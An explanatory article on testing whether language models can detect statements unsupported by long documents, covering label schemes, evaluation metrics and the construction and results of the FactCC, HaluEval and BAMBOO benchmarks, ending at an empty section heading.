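# Testing whether language models can detect false sentences about long documents

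## The task of deciding whether a long document supports a sentence

A hallucination about a document is a statement that the document contradicts or does not support. Language models produce such statements when they summarise reports, answer questions about contracts or retell the plots of novels. The wording is usually fluent, so a reader can find the error only by going back to the document. Hallucination detection automates that check. The detector may be a small classifier trained for the purpose or an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to give a verdict.

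In a common test, a detector receives a long document and one statement, and must classify the statement as supported or unsupported by the document. Whoever builds the test must know the right answer beforehand. People can read what models wrote and mark the errors, but this takes time with a news article and far more with a novel. It is faster to create errors deliberately, by altering a true sentence or making up a false one. An error made on purpose, for a test or a training set, is called an injected hallucination, while one that a model made by accident while doing its task is called a natural hallucination. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a meta-study of detection benchmarks, lists this difference among the reasons why scores from different benchmarks often cannot be compared.

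### A harbour report and three sentences about it

Imagine the annual report of a harbour authority, sixty pages long. At 400 words a page it has 24,000 words, or about 32,000 tokens (a token is the unit of text a language model reads, roughly three quarters of an English word). Somewhere in the middle stands this passage:

> Divers found cracks in four supports of the north pier in February 2019. The authority closed the pier in March and reopened it in November, after repairs that cost €2.3 million.

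The source is the document against which the detector checks a statement, in this case the harbour report. The statement is called the hypothesis, and it can be a sentence, a whole summary or an answer to a question. "The north pier reopened in November 2019" is a true hypothesis. Changing one word of it produces an edit, such as "The north pier reopened in June 2019." An insertion is a whole invented sentence that a test builder might add to an otherwise accurate summary, such as "Local fishermen protested against the closure" when the sixty-page report mentions no protest.

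The sentence is a hallucination even if the fishermen did protest, because the test concerns faithfulness to the source, not truth in the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two as faithfulness and factuality. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of flawed summaries, gives an example in which "water is odorless" is a hallucination because the passage states that water has a smell. Conversely, "November" would count as supported even if the harbour authority had misprinted the month.

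Some researchers prefer a less strict rule for summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss an article about a London mayoral election that never gives the year. A summary that adds "2016" is correct and arguably better for it, and they accept such additions if the facts are right. *TRUE* (2022), which brings eleven annotated datasets into one format, uses the strict rule on the ground that the task is better defined when only the input text counts. That argument is strong for a test, because a label that depends only on the source can be settled by reading it, whereas a label that depends on the world needs a researcher who knows the subject. The drawback is that a detector has to disregard relevant facts that are not in the source.

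Under a strict standard, a document can still support a sentence that it does not state word for word. "The north pier was out of use that summer" appears nowhere in the passage, but anyone who reads that the pier closed in March and reopened in November will accept it. This relation is called entailment, which means that the source, read normally, makes the hypothesis true. Maynez and colleagues likewise do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations.

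### From three labels to two

The idea of entailment comes from natural language inference (NLI), an older task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the relation between them as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave paid annotators a photo caption and asked them to write another that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). In the harbour example, the source entails the sentence with "November", contradicts the one with "June", and is neutral towards the one about the fishermen.

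But the fit depends on the assumption that both texts describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. These contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. Similarly, "June" contradicts the harbour report only because readers assume that the pier reopened once that year. Some edits also produce no contradiction. If "four supports" becomes "four wooden supports", the source neither confirms nor rules out the new detail.

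*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) points out that neutral can also mean two different things. An annotator may see no good reason for either of the other labels, or good reasons for both. A long document can give good reasons for both, since page 12 may give one month and page 41 another. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for checking claims against search results, labels both cases "inconclusive".

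Hallucination tests usually have two labels, and the useful distinction is between entailment and everything else. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated response as one that contradicts the document or introduces information not grounded in it, and uses a single yes-or-no label to cover both. *TRUE* likewise counts both refuted and neutral texts as inconsistent. The June sentence and the one about the fishermen would therefore both be labelled "not supported".

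Other ways of reducing three labels to two fail to detect the insertion. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists three rules for a model that scores each label. Suppose the scores for the fishermen are 0.04 for entailment, 0.93 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction, and the threshold is 0.5.

- Answer "supported" only if the entailment score passes the threshold. It does not, so the insertion correctly comes out as unsupported.
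- Answer "not supported" only if the contradiction score passes the threshold. It does not either, so the insertion goes through as supported.
- Drop the neutral score and compare the other two. Entailment now has 0.04 out of 0.07, or 57%, and again the insertion goes through. Had the contradiction score been 0.05, entailment would have had 44% and the answer would have flipped.

In the last case, the verdict depends on a difference of 0.02 between two scores that both amount to "no". An LLM judge has much the same problem when it is prompted to decide whether the document "entails or contradicts" the sentence. Neither answer is correct in the fishermen example, but the judge may still pick "contradicts" and get a point for a relation that does not hold. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a model, guards against this confusion with a hard rule in its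 prompt that the verdict is "insufficient", never "refuted", if the evidence does not mention something. A two-way prompt can avoid the problem more simply. One in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) instructs the model to answer YES only if the story logically entails the hypothesis, and NO otherwise.

Injected errors add a complication because they are labelled by how they were made. If a test builder changes the month in a sentence to June, the sentence is labelled hallucinated. But Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021), in *DocNLI*, a dataset of document-length NLI pairs, warn that "fake" and "not entailed" are different concepts, since a doctored text can still follow from its source. If page 41 of the harbour report mentions that the pier's eastern half reopened in June, the edited sentence is at least defensible and its label is doubtful.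 A longer source has more passages that might support an edited sentence, and it is less likely that anyone has checked them all.

### What length changes

A detector needs only the passage about the pier to refute the June sentence or confirm the November one. No passage shows that the fishermen's protest is missing from the source, so to establish this the detector has to search the whole source and find no mention of it.

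The asymmetry shows up in how people annotate documents. In *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) paired contracts with sentences such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination" and had annotators mark the passages that justify each label. A contract in their training set has 78 candidate passages on average. When the contract entails or contradicts the sentence, one or two passages are usually enough evidence. The dataset defines no evidence for the "not mentioned" label because there is nothing to mark. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) works with the same contracts and the same lack of evidence for that label. The instructions in *VeriTrail* (2025) allow human checkers to choose "insufficient evidence" for lack of relevant material only after they have searched thoroughly.

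Schuster and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Their model scores the hypothesis against each sentence of the source separately, then keeps the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score. The verdict is "neutral" only if neither score passes the threshold, so a single sentence can produce a verdict of entailment or contradiction.

Suppose a detector checks an insertion against a document one passage at a time, and mistakes an irrelevant passage for support once in a thousand times, independently each time. Over the 78 passages of a contract, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999^78, or 7.5%. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains about 3,300 passages of 30 tokens, which raises the chance to 96%. Language models take in the whole text together and their mistakes are not independent, so these figures don't predict how any actual system would perform. But they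 show why an error rate that looks negligible on a paragraph may matter on a book.

Irrelevant passages can also look relevant. Schuster and colleagues mention sentences such as "We discuss later whether X", which share nearly all their words with X but don't establish whether X is true. The harbour report might well contain "The board considered how local fishermen would react to the closure." A detector that relies on resemblance would accept that sentence as evidence and search no further.

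Length affects true hypotheses in the opposite way, by making them seem unsupported. If the detector overlooks the passage about the pier, it cannot distinguish the November sentence from the one about the fishermen's protest, which has no support in the document. The supporting facts may also lie far apart, so the detector must find several and combine them.

Insertions may not be harder to catch than edits. An edit changes only a word or two of a true sentence, so a detector can find the right passage and still miss that the month is wrong. An insertion may be easy to spot because its subject is so unlike anything in the document. Checking an edit requires comparing it closely with one passage, while checking an insertion requires searching the whole document, so a test that contains only one kind measures only one of these abilities.

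### Counting right and wrong answers

Take 200 hypotheses about the harbour report, half of them hallucinated, and a detector that gives these answers:

| | Detector answers "hallucinated" | Detector answers "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hallucinated hypotheses | 80 | 20 |
| 100 supported hypotheses | 30 | 70 |

Such a table is called a confusion matrix. Most scores computed from it require choosing a positive class, the label the detector is meant to find. With "hallucinated" as the positive class for now, the 80 are true positives (TP), the 20 are false negatives (FN), the 30 are false positives (FP) and the 70 are true negatives (TN).

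Precision is the share of items labeled positive that are truly positive, TP / (TP + FP). Here that is 80 out of 110, or 72.7%. Recall is the share of truly positive items that are labeled positive, TP / (TP + FN), which is 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which does not depend on the number of true negatives, and here it is 76.2%.

Some studies instead treat "supported" as the positive class. The same detector answers then give a precision of 70 out of 90, a recall of 70% and an F1 of 73.7%. Low precision now means that the detector labels too many hallucinated sentences as supported, whereas with "hallucinated" as the positive class it means that the detector flags too many supported sentences. A reader who sees "precision 55%" cannot tell which of these faults the detector has without knowing which class is positive.

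| | "Hallucinated" positive | "Supported" positive | Always the positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 72.7% | 77.8% | 50% |
| Recall | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| F1 | 76.2% | 73.7% | 66.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column shows a detector that labels every item positive without reading anything. On a balanced set, half of its labels are right, so its precision is 50%. It misses no positive item, so its recall is 100% and its F1 is 66.7%. A detector that finds 60 of the 100 hallucinations and raises 40 false alarms does better than chance, yet its F1 is only 60%. High recall with precision near 50% is therefore a reason to suspect that the detector may simply favor the positive label.

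Balanced accuracy exposes this. It averages the share of hallucinated items and the share of supported items that the detector labels correctly, here 80% and 70%, and any constant answer scores 50%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average. Neither measure changes if the positive and negative classes are swapped. When a model gives the same answer every time, the MCC formula gives 0 divided by 0. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) uses a limit argument to set the score to 0 in this case.

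Some tests pair each false claim with a true one that closely resembles it. For example, one might say "June" where the other says "November". Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the detector labels both claims correctly. A detector that always gives the same label scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. Of these measures, pair accuracy therefore penalises bias towards one label the most.

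### When hallucinations are rare

The share of hypotheses that are hallucinated, called the base rate, is half in the example but may be far from half in real use. It varies widely even among the annotated datasets in *TRUE*, where 18% of the summaries in one set are inconsistent with their source, compared with 90% in another.

Recall does not depend on the base rate, and neither does the false alarm rate, the share of truly negative items that wrongly get the positive label. Precision does. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the relation from Bayes' theorem. With recall r, false alarm rate f and a share p of positive items,

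precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all items that the detector correctly labels positive, and the denominator is the share it labels positive, correctly or not. For the harbour detector, with "hallucinated" as the positive class, r is 0.8 and f is 0.3. At p = 0.5, the formula gives the earlier 72.7%. If one sentence in twenty is a hallucination, precision drops to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.285), or 12.3%, so about seven in eight alarms are false.

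With "supported" as the positive class, p is the share of supported sentences, 0.95, while r is 0.7 and f is 0.2. The same detector on the same text now has a precision of 98.5%. That is high, but approving every sentence without reading it would give 95%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend that measure for choosing LLM judges because it does not change with the base rate. It remains 75% here, whereas MCC falls from 0.50 to 0.23. Balanced accuracy suits comparisons of detectors across test sets, but someone who has to read the alarms will want to know that most of them are wrong. Collot and colleagues also show that an imperfect judge distorts estimates of how often a model hallucinates. The harbour detector would flag 32.5% of sentences at a true rate of 5% and 37.5% at a true rate of 15%, so a threefold difference between two models would look small.

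Brabec and colleagues conclude that a test set does not need to match the real base rate, because r and f from a balanced test are enough to compute precision for any p. The calculation assumes that the positive and negative items in the test resemble those in use, which may not hold for injected hallucinations. If the errors models make unprompted are subtler than a swapped month, r will be lower in use than in the test, and correcting for the base rate will not show the difference.

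## How FactCC and HaluEval manufacture false sentences

Tests on long documents still use methods for making false sentences that come from two older datasets of mostly short texts. FactCC (2019) alters true sentences by rule, and HaluEval (2023) uses ChatGPT to write false ones. Their scores are out of date, because FactCC's classifier is older than ChatGPT and a fine-tuned detector had nearly solved HaluEval by 2026.

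### Edits made by rule

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wanted to train a classifier to check summaries, but no labelled examples existed. They tried paying crowd workers for labels but found the results too unreliable. When three workers each judged 100 summary sentences, their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

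FactCC uses a program to make labelled sentences from news articles. The program picks a random sentence from an article and labels it "supported", because the article contains it. A paraphrase of the sentence gets the same label. The program then applies its rules to both, and every rule that changes the meaning produces a sentence labelled "hallucinated". Suppose it picks this sentence from the harbour report: "Anna Berg said that her divers had inspected 14 piers by June."

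| Rule | Possible result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | According to Anna Berg, her divers had examined 14 piers by June. | Supported |
| Entity swap | Lisbon said that her divers had inspected 14 piers by June. | Hallucinated |
| Number swap | Anna Berg said that her divers had inspected 60 piers by June. | Hallucinated |
| Pronoun swap | Anna Berg said that your divers had inspected 14 piers by June. | Hallucinated |
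| Negation | Anna Berg said that her divers had not inspected 14 piers by June. | Hallucinated |
| Noise | Anna Berg said that her divers divers had inspected 14 piers by June. | Unchanged |

Paraphrases come from back-translation, in which Google's translation service turns the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and then back into English. For the entity and number swaps, a tagger marks the names, dates and quantities in both the sentence and the article, and the program replaces one in the sentence with a random one of the same type from the article. The paper counts dates as numbers, but the code that Kryściński and colleagues released has a separate rule for them. People, places and institutions all count as one type, so the results can be absurd, as in a published example where the football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

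The pronoun rule replaces a gendered pronoun with another pronoun of the same grammatical type, such as "his" with "your". Negation adds "not" after an auxiliary verb, or removes it if it is already there. Noise repeats or deletes random words to prepare the classifier for the clumsy output of summarisation models.

FactCC therefore creates every false sentence by editing an existing one. The replacement names and numbers all occur somewhere in the article, so a classifier has to check whether they belong in that place, not just whether the article contains them. But this also means the classifier is not trained on names and events that the article never mentions.

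### A classifier trained on edits

The program produced 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them hallucinated. Kryściński and colleagues used these to fine-tune the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model from 2018. The model receives the article and the sentence together and gives one of two labels.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. This is less than one page of the harbour report, so the passage about the pier would never reach the classifier. A public port of the model, *FactCC factuality prediction model*, keeps the sentence whole and cuts only the source. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) extended the classifier to 8,192 tokens for longer documents, but that limit would still cover only about a quarter of the harbour report.

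To test FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 sentences that ten summarisation models had written about CNN and Daily Mail articles, so the errors occurred naturally. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 72.65%, against 51.39% for a BERT model trained on general NLI data. FactCC did worse than the NLI model on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very condensed one-sentence summaries, scoring 54.11% against 59.92%.

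FactCC's F1 scores show why it matters which class counts as positive. On the CNN/DailyMail sentences, Kryściński and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.51 in the 2019 preprint and 0.86 in the published version, although balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 74.15% to 72.65%. They had corrected some misaligned test examples, but that can hardly explain the increase, because the NLI model's F1 rose from 0.09 to 0.86 while its balanced accuracy stayed at about 51%. Most likely the positive class changed from "hallucinated" to "supported", or the averaging method changed. FactCC's balanced accuracy is evidence that it can find errors, but its F1 of 0.86 is not, because the NLI model gets the same F1 while barely beating chance.

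In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained three classifiers on 50,000 of FactCC's rule-generated examples, enough to reproduce the original performance. Accuracy was consistently above 90% on edits held back from training, but between 72% and 77% on the natural errors in the CNN/DailyMail test. When they repeated the experiment with edits of XSum summaries, the classifiers scored between 50.9% and 53.6% on natural errors, little better than chance.

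Goyal and Durrett also read the summaries and classified their errors. Of the errors that the summarisation model BART made on XSum, 60% introduced information that was not in the article. FactCC's swaps cannot produce these errors because they take their replacements from the article. On CNN/DailyMail, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there. No FactCC rule merges two sentences. Kryściński and colleagues had noticed a related gap, as most of their classifier's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot at once but which are hard to write as a rule.

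Human labels helped a great deal on XSum. With 2,000 labelled summaries, a plain sentence classifier reached 65.6%, and one that also learned to locate the error within the sentence reached 78.7%. But the best model trained this way scored 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, well below the models trained on edits. Natural errors are therefore better training data only if they are the kind the detector will encounter.

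### False summaries written by ChatGPT

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt instead of rules. ChatGPT received a text and a correct output, and wrote a false version of that output. The resulting dataset has 10,000 false answers to questions, 10,000 false replies in conversations and 10,000 false summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles.

The prompt for summaries casts ChatGPT as a "hallucination summary generator" and requires a summary that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". It may be only about five words longer than the correct one. The prompt describes three methods, each with worked examples. If the sentence about Anna Berg were the correct summary, they might give:

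- Add something that may be true but does not follow from the document: "Anna Berg said that her experienced divers had inspected 14 piers by June."
- Invent something false: "Anna Berg said that her divers had inspected 14 piers by June and found a wartime bomb."
- Contradict the document: "Anna Berg said that storms had kept her divers away from all 14 piers until July."

FactCC's rules could not have inserted the bomb into a sentence. All three sentences also read more naturally than "Lisbon said that her divers had inspected 14 piers."

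ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each item, one after receiving all the instructions at once and the other after receiving them piece by piece in a conversation. A second prompt then had ChatGPT choose the "best and correct summary" of the two. The worked examples in this prompt pair a correct summary with a false one, but the actual candidates are both supposed to be false. The chosen version went into the dataset, and Li and colleagues expected it to be the one closest to the truth and therefore the hardest to detect.

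Human labellers checked a different part of HaluEval. Li and colleagues took 52,000 general user queries, had ChatGPT answer each three times, and kept the 5,000 whose answers differed most, since disagreement is a sign of hallucination. Three people labelled each response, with high agreement (kappa 0.81), and found hallucinations in 977, or 19.5%. These hallucinations occurred naturally. The selection favoured difficult queries, so 19.5% is not ChatGPT's general error rate. Li and colleagues describe no human check of this kind for the 30,000 injected hallucinations.

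### ChatGPT's accuracy on HaluEval

In the detection test, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT either the correct or the false version of each item, chosen at random, and asked whether it contained "non-factual or hallucinated information". They also tried adding facts from Wikipedia and having ChatGPT write out its reasoning.

| Task | What ChatGPT saw | Accuracy | With added facts | With reasoning |
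|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Question and answer | 62.59% | 76.83% | 59.58% |
| Conversations | Earlier turns and reply | 72.40% | 73.80% | 71.39% |
| Summaries | Document and summary | 58.53% | – | 61.21% |
| General queries | Query and response | 79.44% | 90.73% | 86.50% |

Only the summaries tested faithfulness to a source in the basic setting. For questions, ChatGPT had to rely on what it knew about the world, which explains why added facts raised its accuracy by 14 points. The 79.44% on general queries looks like the best result, but a detector that always answered "no hallucination" would get 80.5%, because that is the share of clean responses. (Elsewhere Li and colleagues give 86.22% as the starting point for the last two columns, without explaining the difference.)

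ChatGPT's accuracy of 58.53% on summaries is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Li and colleagues count 3,868 hallucinated summaries that ChatGPT failed to recognise, but their breakdown of that count cannot be right. It attributes 3,106 of the misses to the method of adding unstated information, and the dataset contains only 2,614 such summaries. If the total is still correct, these misses make up over nine tenths of ChatGPT's errors on the task, which would mean that it had a strong tendency to approve summaries.

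Other models of the time did no better on summaries. Claude 2 scored 57.75% and GPT-3 51.23%. Alpaca, a small open model, scored 20.63%, so far below chance that it probably often gave neither of the two permitted answers. The test may have been unfair to ChatGPT in particular, since ChatGPT had selected the false versions that it found most convincing, but the evidence is mixed. Claude 2 scored seven points higher than ChatGPT on questions and almost eight points lower on conversations.

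Length can also make HaluEval's false answers easier to detect. Correct answers can be very short, such as "Conservative", so the allowance of five extra words can make a false answer several times as long. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, both in HaluEval and when models hallucinate without being asked to. A detector trained on such data may do well partly by measuring length. HaluEval's questions also don't test whether a model can read a long document. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), even the longest text accompanying a question would fill no more than about four pages of the harbour report.

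### When the label is wrong

FactCC and HaluEval both label a sentence by how it was made, so a sentence labeled "hallucinated" may be true, and one labeled "supported" may be false.

Rules make the first mistake, labeling a true sentence false, because they ignore meaning. If the date rule changes "by June" to "by November" in the sentence about Anna Berg, the source still entails the sentence, because if her divers had inspected 14 piers by June, they had also done so by November. Noise can also make a negated sentence true again if it deletes the word "not".

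A model prompted to write a false sentence can write a true one instead. Suppose ChatGPT produces the sentence about the wartime bomb as one candidate, and "Anna Berg said that her divers had inspected more than a dozen piers by June" as the other. The second candidate is true, since 14 is more than a dozen. A judge choosing the "best and correct" summary should select it, and it then enters the dataset as a hallucination. HaluEval's filter thus favours candidates that are accidentally true. If 5% of candidates were accidentally true, independently of each other, and the judge always preferred a true one, then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the final items would be mislabelled.

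One of the worked examples in HaluEval's prompt is doubtful. The document says that a dog walker found a chameleon in Marl Park, that it had to be put down, and that an animal charity called it "abandoned and neglected". The supposedly hallucinated summary says that a chameleon from a Cardiff park was put down after its owners had abandoned and neglected it. Nearly all of this is in the document. The document doesn't mention Cardiff, but the "right" summary also places the animal in Cardiff Bay. Both summaries are therefore hallucinated by the strict standard, though arguably acceptable by a more lenient one. HaluEval also uses this example to show the detector what a hallucination looks like.

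Sentences labeled "supported" are more reliable in FactCC than in HaluEval. FactCC takes them directly from the article, so only a bad translation or noise that happens to change the meaning can make them false. HaluEval uses the reference summaries that come with the articles. Goyal and Durrett consider those of CNN/DailyMail generally reliable, but for XSum they cite Maynez and colleagues' finding that 75% are noisy or non-factual. Using XSum references as true items would therefore mislabel many of them. The false items would be less affected, because a flawed summary is still false after an error is added.

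Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect detector. If a share *a* of the items labelled "hallucinated" is really supported, and a share *b* of the items labelled "supported" is really hallucinated, a perfect detector gets a balanced accuracy of 1 − (a + b)/2. With *a* at 10% and *b* at 20%, that is 85%. If "hallucinated" is the positive class and there are equal numbers of each label, the detector's measured recall is 90% and its measured precision is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

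Neither Kryściński and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report how often their labels are wrong, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their false items depends on how well ChatGPT follows complex instructions, and that the items still need quality control. PHANTOM, a later test on financial filings, did measure how often its generator failed. In HaluEval, label errors alone could hardly account for ChatGPT's 58.53% accuracy on summaries, since about two labels in five would have to be wrong. Label errors matter more for strong detectors, because once accuracy is above 90%, a few per cent of wrong labels can account for much of the remaining error.

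## BAMBOO's tests on altered statements about research papers

HaluEval's false summaries were about news articles. In *BAMBOO*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2023), three of whom had worked on HaluEval, applied the same method to research papers. BAMBOO is a set of ten datasets for models that accept long inputs, and two of the datasets, SenHallu and AbsHallu, test hallucination detection. The five models tested in 2023 are long obsolete, but their scores are worth examining because most of the models accepted nearly every false statement and still got an F1 well above the baseline printed in the paper.

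### Sentences and abstracts from 2023 papers

The sources are papers on natural language processing from the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive. Dong and colleagues used only papers released in 2023, because the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo ended in September 2021 and that of Claude 2 in early 2023. A model trained on a paper might memorise its abstract and then identify an altered version without using the source. Dong and colleagues kept the plain text and discarded images, tables and footnotes. That may have removed the evidence for some true statements, since many results in this field appear in tables.

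SenHallu uses single sentences as hypotheses, and AbsHallu uses abstracts. Each has 200 items with inputs of up to 4,000 tokens and 200 with inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The longer sets are usually called "16k", but Dong and colleagues give their average input as about 6,400 tokens, or twelve pages of the harbour report. The shorter sets average about 3,200 tokens.

ChatGPT made each false hypothesis by changing a few words in a correct one or inserting an invented sentence. Dong and colleagues don't report how many were made each way, or score the two kinds separately. They also don't describe any human check of the false hypotheses. *SciHallu* (Hossain and colleagues, 2025) presents a later dataset of altered scientific text, with items validated by experts and an explanation of each change.

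*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) reprints one item of each kind. The AbsHallu item is a true statement about a paper on training language models with machine-translated text. According to the item, "models trained exclusively on translated data offer competitive results" on nine language tasks. The SenHallu item is a false statement about a method for summarising legal opinions. According to the item, the method uses "document structure information" to generate several candidate summaries and then ranks them by how well they match the document's "argument role". The original sentence presumably had argument roles guiding the generation and argument structure guiding the ranking.

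That edit is harder to detect than most of FactCC's because it reads naturally, and a detector that only checks whether the paper mentions argument roles, structure, candidates and ranking will find all of them. In both reprinted items, the source seems to start at the introduction, so the detector could not look up the original sentence in the abstract.

The detector had to decide whether the hypothesis "entails or contradicts" the paper. (Taken literally, this is backwards, since the paper would entail the hypothesis.) This wording works for the edit about legal opinions, but neither answer is correct for an insertion like the one about the fishermen's protest.

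### Results for five models

Dong and colleagues tested two commercial models (OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k and Anthropic's Claude 2) and three small open models (ChatGLM2, Vicuna and LongChat). Each cell gives precision, recall and F1 as percentages.

| Model | SenHallu, up to 4k | SenHallu, 4k to 16k | AbsHallu, up to 4k | AbsHallu, 4k to 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-16k | 68.1 / 96.0 / 79.7 | 62.7 / 99.0 / 76.7 | 57.2 / 99.0 / 72.5 | 55.6 / 100 / 71.4 |
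| Claude 2 | 69.3 / 97.0 / 80.8 | 67.3 / 99.0 / 80.2 | 58.2 / 99.0 / 73.3 | 56.8 / 100 / 72.5 |
| ChatGLM2 | 52.7 / 96.0 / 68.1 | 52.9 / 100 / 69.2 | 50.0 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 50.5 / 100 / 66.7 |
| Vicuna | 67.7 / 99.0 / 69.3 | 56.4 / 92.9 / 70.2 | 53.3 / 88.0 / 66.4 | 51.0 / 99.0 / 67.3 |
| LongChat | 51.2 / 100 / 67.8 | 50.3 / 100 / 66.9 | 50.0 / 100 / 66.7 | 50.3 / 100 / 66.9 |
| Random guessing | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |

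The positive class in these scores is "supported", so high recall and low precision mean that the models accepted almost every supported statement but missed many hallucinations. Taking "hallucinated" as the positive class would wrongly suggest that they found almost every hallucination and raised too many false alarms. Dong and colleagues write that most models "can hardly capture those hallucinations, resulting in low precision", and missed hallucinations lower precision only if "supported" is the positive class. The counts that Seo and colleagues publish for their own run on these items confirm this, because their recall figures match the number of supported statements that each model accepted.

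The figures also show that each set has 100 supported and 100 hallucinated statements. LongChat had 100% recall and 50.0% precision on the shorter AbsHallu set, so it accepted every supported statement, and these made up half of all the statements it accepted. Nearly all the other recalls are whole percentages, as expected with 100 supported statements.

Precision, recall and the class sizes determine the confusion matrix. On the longer SenHallu set, gpt-3.5 accepted 99 of the 100 supported statements. These made up 62.7% of all the statements it accepted, so it accepted 158 in total (99 / 0.627), including 59 hallucinated ones.

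| gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, SenHallu, 4k to 16k | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 supported statements | 99 | 1 |
| 100 hallucinated statements | 59 | 41 |

The same calculation for every model gives the number of hallucinated statements, out of 100, that it rejected:

| Model | SenHallu, up to 4k | SenHallu, 4k to 16k | AbsHallu, up to 4k | AbsHallu, 4k to 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-16k | 55 | 41 | 26 | 20 |
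| Claude 2 | 57 | 52 | 29 | 24 |
| ChatGLM2 | 14 | 11 | 1 | 0 or 2 |
| Vicuna | 13 or 53 | about 28 | 23 | 5 |
| LongChat | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two cells have two values because the published figures disagree. For Vicuna on the shorter SenHallu set, a precision of 67.7% and a recall of 99% would give an F1 of 80.4, but the published F1 is 69.3. The precision is more likely to be wrong, since the other two figures imply a precision of about 53%, and another run of the same model on the same items has a precision of 54.7%. The discrepancy for ChatGLM2 is trivial, as an F1 of 66.7 implies that the model rejected no statements and a precision of 50.5% implies that it rejected two.

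### Accepting every statement

Accepting every statement gives an F1 of 66.7 on a balanced set, so random guessing, which gives 50, is a poor baseline for these scores. On the longer AbsHallu set, LongChat accepted 199 of the 200 statements and still scored 17 points above random guessing. On the same set, gpt-3.5 scored 21 points above random guessing but less than five points above 66.7.

A detector that distinguishes supported statements from hallucinated ones can even get a lower F1 than one that does not. On the shorter AbsHallu set, Vicuna accepted 88 supported statements and rejected 23 hallucinated ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55.5%. Its F1 was 66.4, lower than the 66.7 that LongChat got by accepting every statement.

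The balanced accuracy of gpt-3.5 is 75.5% and 70% on the two SenHallu sets, and 62.5% and 60% on the two AbsHallu sets. Claude 2 is slightly better on all four, with 77%, 75.5%, 64% and 62%, although gpt-3.5 was usually ahead elsewhere in BAMBOO. One possible reason for the exception, as with HaluEval, is that ChatGPT wrote the false statements. But the gap is small for sets of this size, since a count such as 41 out of 100 hallucinated statements has a 95% margin of error of about ten either way.

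Abstracts were clearly harder than sentences. One reason may be that an altered abstract is still mostly correct. If ChatGPT changed one sentence out of six, a detector has to reject the whole abstract even though the paper supports the other five sentences. A detector that judges only whether the abstract generally matches the paper will wrongly accept it.

Neither formatting nor bad labels can explain much of the tendency to accept. Dong and colleagues count any answer in the wrong format as incorrect, which severely lowered Claude 2's scores on other BAMBOO tasks. Such answers must have been rare here, because a recall of 97% or more allows at most three incorrect answers among the supported statements. Some of the statements that ChatGPT wrote to be false may well have been true by accident, but Seo and colleagues later had the items screened by GPT-4o and then by their own team. Of the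 61 hallucinated AbsHallu statements that remained, Mistral-7B rejected only three and Llama-3-8B only one.

The results for the weaker models also seem reproducible. The *BAMBOO* page in the documentation for LOOM-Scope, an evaluation toolkit, reports a rerun of ChatGLM2 on the shorter sets, with an F1 of 68.6 on SenHallu and 66.2 on AbsHallu, compared with 68.1 and 66.4 in the original.

### Longer and shorter inputs

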